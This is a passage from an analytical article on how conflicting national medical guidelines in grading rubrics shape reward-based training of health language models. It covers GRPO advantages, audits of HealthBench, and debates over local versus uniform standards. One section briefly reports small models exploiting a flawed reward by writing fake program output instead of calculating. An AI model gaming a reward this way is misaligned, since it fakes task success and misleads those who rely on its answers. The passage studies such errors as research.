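|---|---|---|
| A: stage 1 hypertension | 15/15 = 1.00 | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| B: not hypertension | 2/15 = 0.13 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
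| C: hypertension under the American guideline, not under the English one | 9/15 = 0.60 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| D: no label | 8/15 = 0.53 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

A and B give the patient the same practical advice, yet switching rubrics changes each one's score by 13 points out of 15. C earns the 7 points for one label and loses 6 for the other, so it scores one point more than D, which avoids the subject.

### What a mixture of rubrics teaches

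Suppose that the training data contain many questions like this one, and that a share $p$ of them have the US rubric while the rest have the UK rubric. If nothing in the questions reveals the country, the model can only learn the answer with the best average score. The averages are

$$\bar{s}_A = p + \tfrac{2}{15}(1-p), \qquad \bar{s}_B = \tfrac{2}{15}p + (1-p), \qquad \bar{s}_C = 0.60, \qquad \bar{s}_D = 0.53$$

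A scores higher than C when $p$ is above 7/13 (about 0.54), and B scores higher than C when $p$ is below 6/13 (about 0.46). C, the answer that reports the disagreement, therefore scores highest only in the narrow range between those values. Outside it, the answer that follows the more common guideline scores highest. Even at an equal split, C scores only 0.60, compared with 0.57 for A and B.

At $p = 0.6$, A scores 0.65 on average, C 0.60, D 0.53 and B 0.48. Training keeps making A more likely as long as it scores best, so after enough training on a 60:40 mixture of rubrics, the model would give nearly every user the American label rather than produce a 60:40 mixture of answers. Many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which would weaken this effect but wouldn't reverse it.

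C wins in a narrow band only because the reward for the right label (7 points) is slightly larger than the penalty for the wrong one (6 points). If the two were equal, the band would disappear. If the penalty were 8, C would score 0.47, less than D. The best answer near an equal split would then give no label, and the model would learn to avoid the patient's question.

The value of $p$ depends on which rubrics and guidelines a developer could collect, so it is unlikely to reflect how many patients live in each country. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) assembled 32,155 recommendations, of which Canada supplied 22.3%, the United Kingdom 21.7% and Germany 19.2%. The United States came fourth, though it has more people than the other three combined. For the man at 134/84, the relevant figure is the share of rubrics that require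 the American label, whichever country their authors come from.

The grader can change that share without anyone editing a rubric. Suppose half the rubrics are American and half are English, but half of the English ones require only "the correct classification" and penalise an incorrect one. If the grader applies the American definition to those, the effective value of $p$ is 0.75. The model would then learn the American answer, even though the developer's records show an even split between the two countries.

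### Whether the penalty applies to an answer with both labels

C's score of 0.60 assumes that the grader applies both the reward and the penalty. Grading instructions don't always settle whether it should. HealthBench's grading prompt, which Hisada and colleagues reproduce, tells the grader to decide whether an answer meets a negative criterion, not whether the answer is good, but adds that a good answer should be marked as not meeting the criterion. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, more directly instructs graders to apply the deduction whenever the answer matches the negative description.

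Answer C includes the statement that 134/84 is not hypertension, but attributes it to the English guideline. Under the US rubric, a literal grader would deduct 6 points, while a grader that read the criterion as "assures this user that he doesn't have hypertension" would not.

Without the penalty, C scores 1.00 under both rubrics. A can match it only if every rubric is American, and B only if every rubric is English, so with any mixture the model learns to report the disagreement. If the grader applies the penalty half the time, C averages 0.80, and A beats it only when more than 77% of the rubrics are American. A stricter grader could withhold the 7 points because C doesn't commit to a label. C would then score 0.13, the same as an answer with the wrong label.

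A few words in the negative criterion can therefore matter more than the balance of countries in the data. The criterion "states that this is not hypertension, without mentioning that guidelines differ" does not penalise C, while "states that this is not hypertension" leaves the grader to decide whether to penalise it. Whether a reward should favour C is a separate question, and the disclosure view, discussed later, is that it should.

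### Opposite signs in the same training run

GRPO, the training algorithm introduced earlier, works with the values $A_i$, usually called advantages, and not with the scores themselves. If the model writes each of the four answers once, the mean under either rubric is 0.567 and the standard deviation is 0.307. The advantages are:

| Answer | US rubric | UK rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A: American label | +1.41 | −1.41 |
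| B: English label | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| C: both labels | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| D: no label | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Training on the US rubric makes "this is stage 1 hypertension" more likely, and training on the UK rubric makes it less likely by the same amount. When the two rubrics are used equally often, the effects on A and B cancel, so training only weakly favours C. Comparing average advantages gives the same crossing points as before, 0.54 and 0.46, because the two rubrics are mirror images.

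As *SetGRPO* (2026) points out, each answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. Whether the grader penalises C therefore affects A as well. If it doesn't, A's advantage under the US rubric falls from 1.41 to 0.92, even though A still has a perfect score. Averaged over an equal mixture, the advantages of A and B are both negative (−0.28), so training makes an answer with only one label less likely.

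The effect of a UK rubric also depends on whether the model ever gives the UK answer, B. Suppose the model has a strong American default and all eight answers in a group are versions of A. The UK rubric gives each of them 0.13, so none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing. If one of the eight is B, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven versions of A get −0.38 each, so even an occasional UK answer can have a strong effect on training.

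The result is different again if the two authors put their criteria into a single rubric. That rubric has 22 positive points available, with a reward and a penalty for each label from each author. A and B both score 9/22 (0.41), C scores 10/22 (0.45) and D scores 8/22 (0.36). No answer can reach half marks. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is now tiny, so C's one-point lead becomes an advantage of +1.41, while A and B get zero. The contradictory rubric would therefore push the model firmly towards reporting both labels, whereas the same criteria in separate rubrics would mostly push it towards the more common guideline. In a real group, answers would also differ on lifestyle advice and other criteria, which would make this effect smaller.

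### Why more data averages out random noise but not this

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors in a reward from systematic ones. A random error is equally likely for any answer of the same true quality. A systematic error depends on the question and on what the answer contains, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Random grader noise would do little harm in the worked example. If the grader misjudged each of the two label criteria 10% of the time, A's average score under the US rubric would fall from 1.00 to 0.91 and B's would rise from 0.13 to 0.22. The gap between them would shrink from 0.87 to 0.69, but A would still be ahead. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of reward errors, describe the general rule for simple right-or-wrong rewards. Random errors multiply the useful signal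 by

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

which here is 0.8. Learning slows down, and more samples make up for much of the loss.

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error by training small models to do long sums. With moderate random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended at about the same accuracy. When the reward also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the models began writing fake program output instead of calculating. The US rubric has a similar flaw for an English patient, because it awards points for the phrase "stage 1 hypertension", which is wrong for him and easy for a model to produce. The severity of the collapse may not carry over to medical rubrics, though, because the sums had one correct answer and an all-or-nothing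 reward.

More reassuring results usually concern random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, studies controlled random flips of test results in programming tasks, and notes that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With the rewards reversed for half the questions, it learned nothing.

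Averaging worked at 40% because most of the rewards still favoured the correct answer. Averaging over a mixture of guidelines also favours the majority answer, but that answer isn't correct for every patient. If 60% of the rubrics are American, more data will make the model give the American label more consistently, including to patients in England.

A better grader doesn't resolve the contradiction either. Gupta and Joshi separate grading errors from rubric errors, and conclude that a more accurate grader fixes only the grading errors. In the worked example, a perfect grader would produce the largest possible gap between A and B under each rubric, so the two rubrics would contradict each other most strongly.

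Developers can estimate how much of a change in scores comes from noise. Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with the translated and the adapted Japanese rubrics. Where a criterion was identical in both, the verdict changed 7.3% of the time, which gives the level of random noise. Where physicians had adapted a criterion to Japan, it changed 25.5% of the time. Those adaptations covered drugs, services and telephone numbers as well as guidelines, so the difference doesn't measure guideline conflict alone. Grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the 7.3%, but most of the additional changes on adapted criteria would remain.

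## What audits of existing medical rubrics have found

The rubrics in the worked example were invented, so they can't show how often real criteria depend on a country. In at least four studies, researchers have looked for such criteria in HealthBench or HealthBench Professional. The headline figures range from under 3% to over 60%, largely because the researchers counted different things. They also seldom separated criteria that depend on a disagreement between guidelines from those that depend on an American insurance rule or a foreign telephone number. The difference matters because a developer can correct a telephone number by looking it up, but has to choose a guideline before correcting a threshold.

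### How much of HealthBench fits Japan

In the broadest audit, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each of the 5,000 HealthBench conversations with its rubric, and had it classify whether the conversation and each rubric entry would apply in Japan directly, with adjustments, or not at all. The model classified 82.1% of the conversations as directly applicable, but only 39.1% of the rubric entries. It marked another 2,855 entries as needing adjustment and 189 as inapplicable. This suggests that patients' questions transfer to another country much better than the standards for a good answer.

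The 39.1% seems to be a share of whole rubrics, not of individual criteria. The paper calls the entries criteria, but they total 5,000, the number of conversations, while HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria. The model therefore seems to have given each conversation's rubric a single label, and a rubric needs adjustment if even one of its criteria does. If every rubric had 11 criteria, the HealthBench median, and each criterion had an independent 8% chance of not fitting Japan, only 40% of rubrics would fit unchanged, although 92% of criteria would. The 8% is an illustration, not an estimate, since criteria in the same rubric tend to share assumptions.

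No Japanese medical expert checked the labels. The published examples also have little to do with guidelines. They include billing for Medicare (the American public insurance for older people), a strong steroid that Japanese patients can't buy without a prescription, and cystic fibrosis, which is very rare in Japan. In another example, GPT-4.1 suggested tofu and natto to a patient with diabetes and missed a criterion that listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yoghurt.

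### The same answers graded with two rubrics

The group's later benchmark, *JHealthBench-L*, covers far fewer conversations but involved physicians throughout. Hisada and colleagues began with 79 consultations in which a patient or other lay person asks for advice. GPT-5.5 drafted a Japanese version of each conversation and criterion, citing Japanese sources. A specialist then accepted, rewrote or deleted each criterion, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The team compares the finished set, which has 1,022 criteria, with a plain machine translation of the same consultations. They budgeted an hour of physicians' time per consultation, a rate at which localising all of HealthBench would take about 5,000 hours for each country.

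About a third of the finished criteria (335) contain a change that two language models both classified as an adaptation to Japan. That share doesn't apply to HealthBench as a whole, because the team drew 270 of its 300 candidate consultations from those expected to need editing.

In 44 of the 79 consultations, the conversation itself needed no change, so the team could grade the same answers from 18 models with both rubrics. The verdict flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had changed, compared with the previous section's figures of 7.3% for re-grading alone and 25.5% for Japan-specific changes. Where GPT-5.5 had only rephrased the translation, the verdict flipped on 10.7% of criteria, not far above the rate for re-grading alone, so new wording by itself explains little of the difference.

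Some of the flips removed unfair deductions. After localisation, answers triggered the Japan-specific negative criteria 7.1 percentage points less often, which suggests that the translated rubrics had been penalising advice that was sound in Japan.

In the chest-pain consultation from the previous section, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to use #7119, a Japanese advice line for urgent cases. The answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the localised one, though the verdicts differed on only 4 of the 25 criteria. One translated criterion required a Brazilian emergency number, and another deducted points because the answer didn't tell the patient to take aspirin while waiting. The gap of 0.33 can't be attributed to guidelines alone, because the emergency number is a local fact and not a clinical recommendation, unlike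 the advice to take aspirin.

The physicians' records give some idea of how often guidelines were involved. The specialist could note one or more kinds of revision for each consultation. Revisions concerned guidelines in 19 of the 79 consultations, drugs and devices in 15, care pathways in 14, language in 11 and emergency contacts in 10. In one consultation, a 50-year-old asks which cancer screening to have. The localised rubric rewards an answer that advises repeating a negative stool test every year, as Japan's programme does. An answer that gave the British interval of two years would miss those points.

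Guideline-related revisions were the most common kind, but they affected only about a quarter of a sample chosen to contain many problems. Hisada and colleagues report a single flip rate for all the Japan-specific changes, so the separate effect of guidelines on the verdicts remains unknown. Localisation raised scores more for managing chronic disease (by 0.041) and for prevention (by 0.051) than for triage, where scores barely moved. Guidelines and public programmes matter most in the first two areas, so the difference may reflect their influence, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for prevention reaches zero.

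The reported decimals also overstate how certain the grading is. Pairs of physicians initially agreed on only 75.6% of judgments about whether an answer met a criterion, then settled their differences. The main grader, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the settled judgments better than the physicians had agreed with each other. But the team had settled judgments only for the localised rubrics, and assumed that the grader worked as well on the translated criteria.

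### Contradictions that have nothing to do with a country

Some of the worst criteria would be wrong in any country. The contradictory antidepressant advice mentioned in the previous section comes from a conversation in which a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression takes 50 mg of sertraline and asks how to feel less groggy. The original rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up, but deducted 10 for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. Hisada and colleagues describe this pair as being about stopping a medicine, but the criteria concern the timing and size of doses. The same rubric gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine and deducted 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding.

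An answer that simply told her to skip a dose would gain 7 points and lose 10. One that told her to ask her psychiatrist about skipping a dose could keep the 7 points, but would need careful wording because a third criterion deducted 8 points for saying that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first. The team resolved this by turning the 7-point reward into a 10-point penalty and limiting the caffeine criterion to amounts beyond about 200 to 300 mg a day.

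In another conversation, the user asks whether to call an air ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure. The rubric deducts 8 points for telling the user what to do as the emergency services arrive, apparently because someone entered the wrong sign. If this criterion were used as a reward, it would train a model to leave out good first-aid advice in every country. The reviewers flagged 67 items in all, and roughly a third of the problems came from HealthBench itself.

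The translated rubrics kept these faults, while the localised ones corrected many of them. The overall difference between the two sets of scores therefore reflects these corrections as well as adaptation to Japan.

### Why a stable ranking can hide errors that matter in training

Despite the flipped verdicts, localisation raised the average score of the 18 models by only 0.027 and left their order much the same. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.817, where 1 means identical order. This means that about 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped order. Someone choosing a model for a Japanese hospital would have reached a similar shortlist with either version.

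An error that lowers every model's score by about the same amount doesn't change their ranking. None of the 54 answers to the chest-pain question gave a Brazilian number, so every model lost the same 9 points. Averaging also hides errors. An error of 0.33 on one of 79 consultations changes a model's average by only 0.004, and an opposite error on another can cancel that change.

Training with GRPO doesn't average errors away in this sense, because it compares one model's answers to one prompt. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the chest-pain question that are identical except that two recommend aspirin. The translated rubric scores those two higher, which gives them an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training pushes the model towards recommending aspirin. If the rubric had no aspirin criterion, all eight answers would tie and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

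The advantages would be the same whether the aspirin criterion were worth one point or ten, for the same reason that a one-point lead counted so heavily in the worked example.

The criterion that required the Brazilian number wrongly failed 48 of the 54 answers, but it would have no effect on training until the model happened to produce such a number. A developer looking for harmful rewards should therefore first check the criteria on which the model's own answers differ, even if answers lose more points on other criteria.

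### An Indian chatbot and American assumptions

In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health that the Myna Mahila Foundation, a charity in Mumbai, developed for women in an underserved community. HealthBench contains 637 conversations on the subject, and the team tried the 330 that consist of a single question. The chatbot answered 244. HealthBench's grader scored the answers consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two team members then read the answers to find out why, and the paper gives seven examples.

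| User's question | What the rubric required | Type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Is it legal to breastfeed in public? | American legal protections, and how laws vary between countries | Law |
| What does it cost to have a contraceptive coil fitted? | American insurance cover and a price in dollars | Insurance and cost |
| What does IVF cost? | Prices in dollars for several world regions | Cost |
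| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Named fish, mostly from the American market | Clinical guidance, applied to a different diet |
| What medicine can I take for depression two weeks after giving birth? | Examples of drugs, such as sertraline, brexanolone and zuranolone | Clinical guidance and access to drugs |
| My period is almost two weeks late. Is this normal? | Explicit advice to take a pregnancy test if sexually active | Clinical guidance, but mainly its wording |
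| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice for a woman aged 48, where the chatbot had assumed 48 hours | Ambiguous question |

Three of the seven examples concern clinical guidance, and none of the three shows an Indian guideline contradicting an American one. Myna Bolo did suggest a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", a phrase Dey and colleagues defend as tactful where sex before marriage is taboo. The chatbot and the rubric both favoured low-mercury fish but differed in which species they named, and the rubric also required warnings about fish such as shark and king mackerel.

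The question about depression comes closest to a clinical disagreement. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told the woman to consult a doctor. Dey and colleagues object that the drugs in the rubric aren't available in India without a prescription, and that the charity designed the chatbot not to suggest medication. But American patients need a prescription for these drugs too, so the example has more to do with the chatbot's intended role than with national guidelines. A doctor in either country might also think the answer should have told a woman who cries every day more about effective treatment.

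In the legal example, whether a model should explain that laws vary depends on where it is used. The user didn't name a country, so a general-purpose model could reasonably include the explanation, but it would clutter a response from a chatbot that serves women in Mumbai.

Dey and colleagues don't report how many of the 244 answers lost points because of a local mismatch, and the reviewers were co-authors working in partnership with the charity. Some low scores had other causes. Many criteria rewarded long, detailed answers, whereas the charity's users prefer short ones, and Dey and colleagues accept that HealthBench also exposed real gaps in the chatbot's knowledge. They would keep HealthBench as a base and add criteria that specify a region and a date. Their examples are good evidence that a rubric can mark down locally suitable answers, but don't show that conflicting guidelines often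 cause this.

### HealthBench Professional checked against guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI should learn from patients' outcomes. As part of that argument, they looked for passages in guidelines or similar documents to support the criteria in HealthBench Professional. They first removed 150 of the 1,135 criteria, on matters such as formatting and asking for context. Gemini 3 Flash then sorted the remaining 985, and the authors inspected the results.

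| Result | Criteria | Share of 985 |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |

Kaul and Khurshid assume that at most 3% of the classifications are wrong, so they claim support for about 86% of the criteria rather than 89%. Errors at that rate would have little effect on the count of 881 supported criteria. But 3% is about 30 criteria, more than the 28 classified as contradictions, so the true number of contradictions could be far from 28.

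They contrast the 86% with large studies of everyday care, which generally find that only 55% to 60% of care follows guidelines. They suggest that physicians who write criteria rely on published documents and leave out some of what they know from practice. The two percentages measure different things, since one is a share of the sentences in a rubric and the other is a share of the care that patients received. Still, if most clinical criteria repeat a guideline, disagreements between guidelines can easily carry over into the rubric.

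### Criteria that one guideline supports and another rejects

The meaning of the 28 and the 881 depends on which guideline the audit used for each criterion. In their appendix, Kaul and Khurshid define support as a verbatim passage in "the authoritative guideline". They don't explain there how they decided which guideline was authoritative, but refer readers to the data published with the paper for further details.

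For many conditions, an auditor could check a criterion against any of several guidelines. The American guideline would support a criterion that rewards telling the man at 134/84 that he has hypertension, but the English one would contradict it. At least one guideline therefore supports each of the 881 criteria, but another may reject it. Some of the 28 may also be correct under a guideline that nobody consulted. The audit shows that physicians rarely wrote clinical criteria without any published support, but it does not show how many of those criteria guideline bodies disagree about.

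*GAPS*, the benchmark that generates its criteria from guidelines, has the same limitation. Readers can trace each criterion to a source, which is an advantage over HealthBench, but they can't tell from that source alone whether another conflicts with it.

An audit of conflicts would need to compare each criterion with several guidelines and record whether each guideline supports it, contradicts it or doesn't cover it. The conflict rate would be the share of criteria that at least one guideline supports and at least one contradicts. None of the four studies measured this rate. A developer with limited time could begin with criteria that contain a threshold, a starting age or a number of days, because guidelines contradict each other most clearly on these.

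The auditor would also have to record each guideline's edition, because a new edition can reverse the advice, as the 2025 American guideline did on drug treatment for the low-risk man whose blood pressure stays at 134/84. The audit behind *InclusionMed* includes a check of whether a benchmark's reference standards still apply as guidelines and policies change. This helps decide which benchmarks to keep, but a benchmark that is broadly up to date can still contain a few outdated thresholds.

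Some criteria are too vague for any such comparison. One criterion in *Health-SCORE* (2026), a set of general criteria for rewarding health models in training, requires answers to follow "the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". No guideline body would object to this criterion, and a conflict arises only when the grader decides which guideline to apply.

The same is true of criteria that require only that an answer be correct. The criterion that the response contains no factual errors appears in the rubrics of 8 of the 79 consultations that Hisada and colleagues localised. One of their reviewers considered it impossible to judge and wanted to delete it, but the team kept it at 5 points. HealthBench's own data offer some support for the reviewer's view. Kaul and Khurshid counted 5,105 cases in which two clinicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate, and the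 clinicians disagreed in 1,258 of them, about a quarter. The labels record only yes or no, so they don't show how often the two clinicians were following different guidelines.

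## Following the patient's national guideline, or one standard for everyone

A developer who finds an American threshold in a rubric for English patients still has to decide what to replace it with. Under the local view, a reward should follow the guideline in force where the patient receives care, so the man with a blood pressure of 134/84 would get different answers in Boston and Leeds. Under the single-standard view, he should get the same answer in both cities, because a reward should follow one guideline, or one synthesis of several, for every user.

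### The case for the local guideline

Guidelines differ partly because health systems do. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, collected 30 questions about brain and spine imaging on which an American society disagrees with a society elsewhere. They trace these disagreements to trade-offs between radiation, cost, speed and how much a scan reveals. For a suspected stroke, American protocols begin with CT, which quickly rules out bleeding so that clot-dissolving treatment can start. French and Korean hospitals favour early MRI, which shows more about the cause and the likely outcome. A model that recommends CT to a French doctor is giving advice that would be sound in an American hospital but doesn't fit how her hospital has planned its stroke care.

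Even the tools for measuring risk can differ between countries. American doctors assess osteoporosis with bone density and FRAX, a fracture-risk calculator with about ten variables. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reports that doctors in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 more variables. An answer that follows normal practice in Vienna would therefore lose points under a criterion that rewards "calculates a FRAX score".

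Supporters of the local view also worry about what happens after the conversation. Suppose a model tells a 42-year-old woman in Manchester to have a mammogram every two years. Her GP can't book her into an NHS programme that starts at 50, so she may waste an appointment, pay for a private scan, or conclude that her doctor is keeping something from her. The man in Leeds might declare hypertension on an insurance form although his doctor has never diagnosed it. These harms are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether local or uniform answers serve users better.

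### The standard of care in court

Courts judge doctors by the standards of the place where they practise. In England, under the Bolam test of 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors in her field would accept what she did as proper. Since the Bolitho case of 1997, a judge can reject that body's opinion if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis. French law expects conscientious care in line with established medical science, which Bazerbachi and colleagues summarise as what a "reasonable clinician working in France" would do. Kaul and Khurshid note that in the United States, the American Law Institute recently clarified the legal role of guidelines in its revised restatement of negligence law, a summary that courts often consult.

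This is a good argument for the local view when the user is a clinician. An English GP who follows a model's American advice may have to defend it in an English court. But the argument doesn't justify penalising every departure from NICE, because the Bolam test allows more than one acceptable practice, and neither the English nor the French test makes a guideline binding in itself. A rubric author therefore has good legal reason to deduct points for advice that no responsible local doctor would defend, but a weaker reason when some would.

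It also matters less when the user is a patient, because these tests apply to doctors' conduct. English law has a separate rule for what doctors tell patients. Since the UK Supreme Court's Montgomery decision in 2015, doctors have had to disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives, which could include a treatment that the national guideline doesn't put first.

### Benchmarks built on national sources

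*ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark, has a written rule for choosing between guidelines. Its physicians could consult a bank of 73 general criteria when they wrote the specific ones for each case. One of the 73 ranks sources in order of preference:

1. Chinese guidelines
2. East Asian guidelines
3. Pan-Asian guidelines
4. Guidelines mainly for European, American or Asian populations
5. Guidelines for all populations

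A model that relies on a lower-ranked source should explain why and say where the advice might not apply. WHO's global guidelines would presumably come last, although they are an obvious candidate for a single standard. The order depends more on geography and ancestry than on resources, so a Japanese guideline would outrank a WHO guideline even for a poorly equipped rural clinic, where WHO's advice might fit better.

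Other criteria in the bank require a model to avoid suggesting drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved, to direct patients to the right tier of hospital, and to help them use public insurance. The physicians used the bank as a reference, not a checklist, so the bank doesn't show how many of the 75,000 final criteria apply the ranking. Senior clinicians also audited about a fifth of the cases for, among other things, alignment with both Chinese and international guidelines, which they could confirm only where the two agree.

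*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) used Brazil's national guidelines as a training reward. The Ministry of Health publishes 178 of them, and managers in the public health system have to follow them. GPT-5.2 used the guidelines to write 1,780 statements in pairs, one true and the other with a changed detail, such as a dose or the interval between tests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was first trained on rewritten versions of all 178 guidelines. It was then trained with GRPO on the statements from 89 of them, with a reward of 1 for a correct true-or-false verdict with at least 50 words of reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

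The GRPO stage raised the small model's accuracy on statements from the other 89 guidelines from 71.1% to 83.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models tested, scored 79.3%. The small model had already seen those guidelines in rewritten form, so the result shows improved recall of Brazilian rules rather than an ability to work out new ones.

The reward is a single verdict rather than a rubric score, but it shows how a developer could apply the local view. One ministry published all the guidelines, so they are less likely to contradict each other than rubrics pooled from several countries. However, the method could teach the model that another country's correct advice is false. If a Brazilian guideline recommends a blood test every six months and the altered statement changes this to three months, a model that accepts the altered statement gets no reward, even if doctors in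 Portugal test every three months. Because the questions are in Portuguese, a user in Lisbon might get the Brazilian rule.

Training on one country's rewritten guidelines also lowered the model's average on five other tests, covering general medicine, school knowledge and following instructions, from 68.8% to 64.1%. The original Qwen model scored 90.0% on the same held-out statements when given relevant passages from the guidelines. A developer who wants local answers might therefore do better to give a model the local guidelines than to train a separate model for each country.

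*Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller British dataset of about 500 questions, each with a guideline sentence as its reference answer. OpenAI's o4-mini picked out specific recommendations from ten guidelines, including the one on hypertension, and wrote patient scenarios to match. The anaphylaxis guideline appears to come from the Resuscitation Council UK, so even this small national set seems to draw on two bodies.

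Ding and colleagues scored answers by how closely their wording matched the reference. This would be a poor reward when the answer depends on a threshold, since an answer that gave 130/80 instead of 140/90 would lose very little. It would be better to turn the guideline sentences into rubric criteria and have a grader check the number.

### When the country is unknown

The local view is hard to apply in practice because users often don't say where they live, and their language is a poor guide to their location. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

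Current models seem to make little use of this clue. When Bazerbachi and colleagues asked their 30 questions in English without naming a guideline, GPT-o3, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large each gave the American answer to 27. In French, they still gave it to between 24 and 26. This shows a strong American default, but the French figures are hard to interpret because a French question could come from Quebec or Senegal. In some cases the competing guideline was British or Canadian, so asking in French did not indicate that it applied.

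Supporters of the local view can reply that the model should ask where the patient lives. Three criteria in the *ClinConsensus* bank together suggest how to reward this. A model should request information it needs, avoid questions that wouldn't affect the decision, and still give whatever advice is safe without the answer. For the man at 134/84, it could recommend lifestyle changes and another measurement immediately, since doctors in Boston and Leeds would both do so, and ask where he lives before telling him whether he has hypertension. A model should lose points if it asks someone with crushing chest pain which country he is in before telling him to call an ambulance.

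In a hospital or a national health app, the developer already knows the country and can put it in the prompt. This is harder in a benchmark such as HealthBench, where the model can ask which country the user is in but the user never gets to respond. The rubric author then has to decide whether asking should earn as many points as answering correctly. Knowing the country isn't always enough, because some countries have rival authorities.

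A more serious objection concerns people in poorer health systems. If a ministry leaves an effective treatment out of its guideline because it can't afford it, a model that follows the guideline might never mention the treatment. The Chinese criterion on unapproved drugs could have this effect in a richer system too. A cancer patient who could travel abroad or join a trial would want to know about a drug that the regulator hasn't yet approved. Such omissions matter most for patients who can't easily get a second opinion, since the model may be their only source of information beyond their own clinic.

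A rubric can reduce this problem by distinguishing between recommending a treatment and mentioning it. It could deduct points from an answer that tells a patient to start a drug she can't get, but not from one that says the drug is available elsewhere and explains why her doctor may not offer it. This brings the local view closer to the disclosure view, although the local guideline would still determine the main recommendation.

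### The case for one standard

The case for a single standard starts from biology. A pill that lowers a patient's blood pressure in Boston should do much the same for a similar patient in Leeds, and a border doesn't change either patient's risk of stroke. If two patients are alike in every respect that affects treatment, it seems unfair to tell only one of them that his blood pressure needs attention.

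Some researchers who work on multilingual AI treat variation between answers as a danger. XLingHealth, a 2024 benchmark that Bui and colleagues review, translates English reference answers into other languages and counts departures from them as errors. The XLingHealth paper justifies this by arguing that "incorrect or incomplete information can have life-threatening consequences". The paper on Apollo, a multilingual medical model, suggests that medical knowledge may be largely independent of language, but accepts that multilingual training may weaken local detail.

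One standard would also solve the problem in the worked example, because the same label would earn the points in every rubric. Developers could check each criterion against one current edition of the guideline and test whether the model answers the same question consistently in 20 languages.

A single standard would also save physicians' time. Each case in *ClinConsensus* took roughly 8 to 16 physician-hours to write, depending on difficulty, and another 2 to 4 to review, or about 35,000 to 40,000 hours for one country's 2,500 cases. Adapting HealthBench takes less time, about 5,000 hours per country based on the Japanese team's budget, but a developer would have to repeat part of the work whenever a guideline changed.

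Automation may weaken this argument. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used Gemini models to turn a medical reference work into 32,621 patient scenarios with grading criteria. The same method can produce criteria for another country if that country has comparable source texts and someone checks the results.

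### One right answer in every language

Many translated benchmarks already apply one standard to everyone. MedExpQA and CasiMedicos translate questions from the Spanish medical licensing exam and keep the Spanish doctors' answers in every language. JMedBench uses English answers as the reference for Japanese. Bui and colleagues found that researchers usually translated benchmarks because medical data in other languages was scarce, and rarely justified the assumption that a correct answer stays correct after translation.

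These benchmarks don't share a standard with one another either. One keeps Spanish answers and another keeps American ones, so a developer who trained on both could reward opposite advice while believing that each had a single right answer. Less commonly, cases are translated into English. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) describes ClinicalBr, a set of 2,892 cases, mostly from reports in Brazilian medical journals, with parallel versions in Portuguese and English. Comparing the two versions is a good way to test whether a model reasons worse in Portuguese. But an American doctor reading the English version might reasonably choose a different treatment from the one in the Brazilian report.

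The assumption is harmless for questions about how a drug works, but it can fail when the answer depends on the country, as with the starting age for cancer screening. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates these two types of question, so nobody knows how many translated answers are wrong for the new country.

### Which standard?

Anyone who favours one standard for everyone has to decide which one to use. WHO's guidelines are the obvious international choice. A developer could instead adopt one national body's guidelines or use a synthesis, such as the International edition of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The table applies each option to a low-risk patient with a blood pressure of 134/84.

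| Candidate | Is it hypertension? | Drug after six months of lifestyle change? | If already on treatment, is he at target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | No definition of its own | No reason to start | Yes |
| AHA/ACC | Yes, stage 1 | Yes | No |
| NICE | No | No reason to start | Yes |
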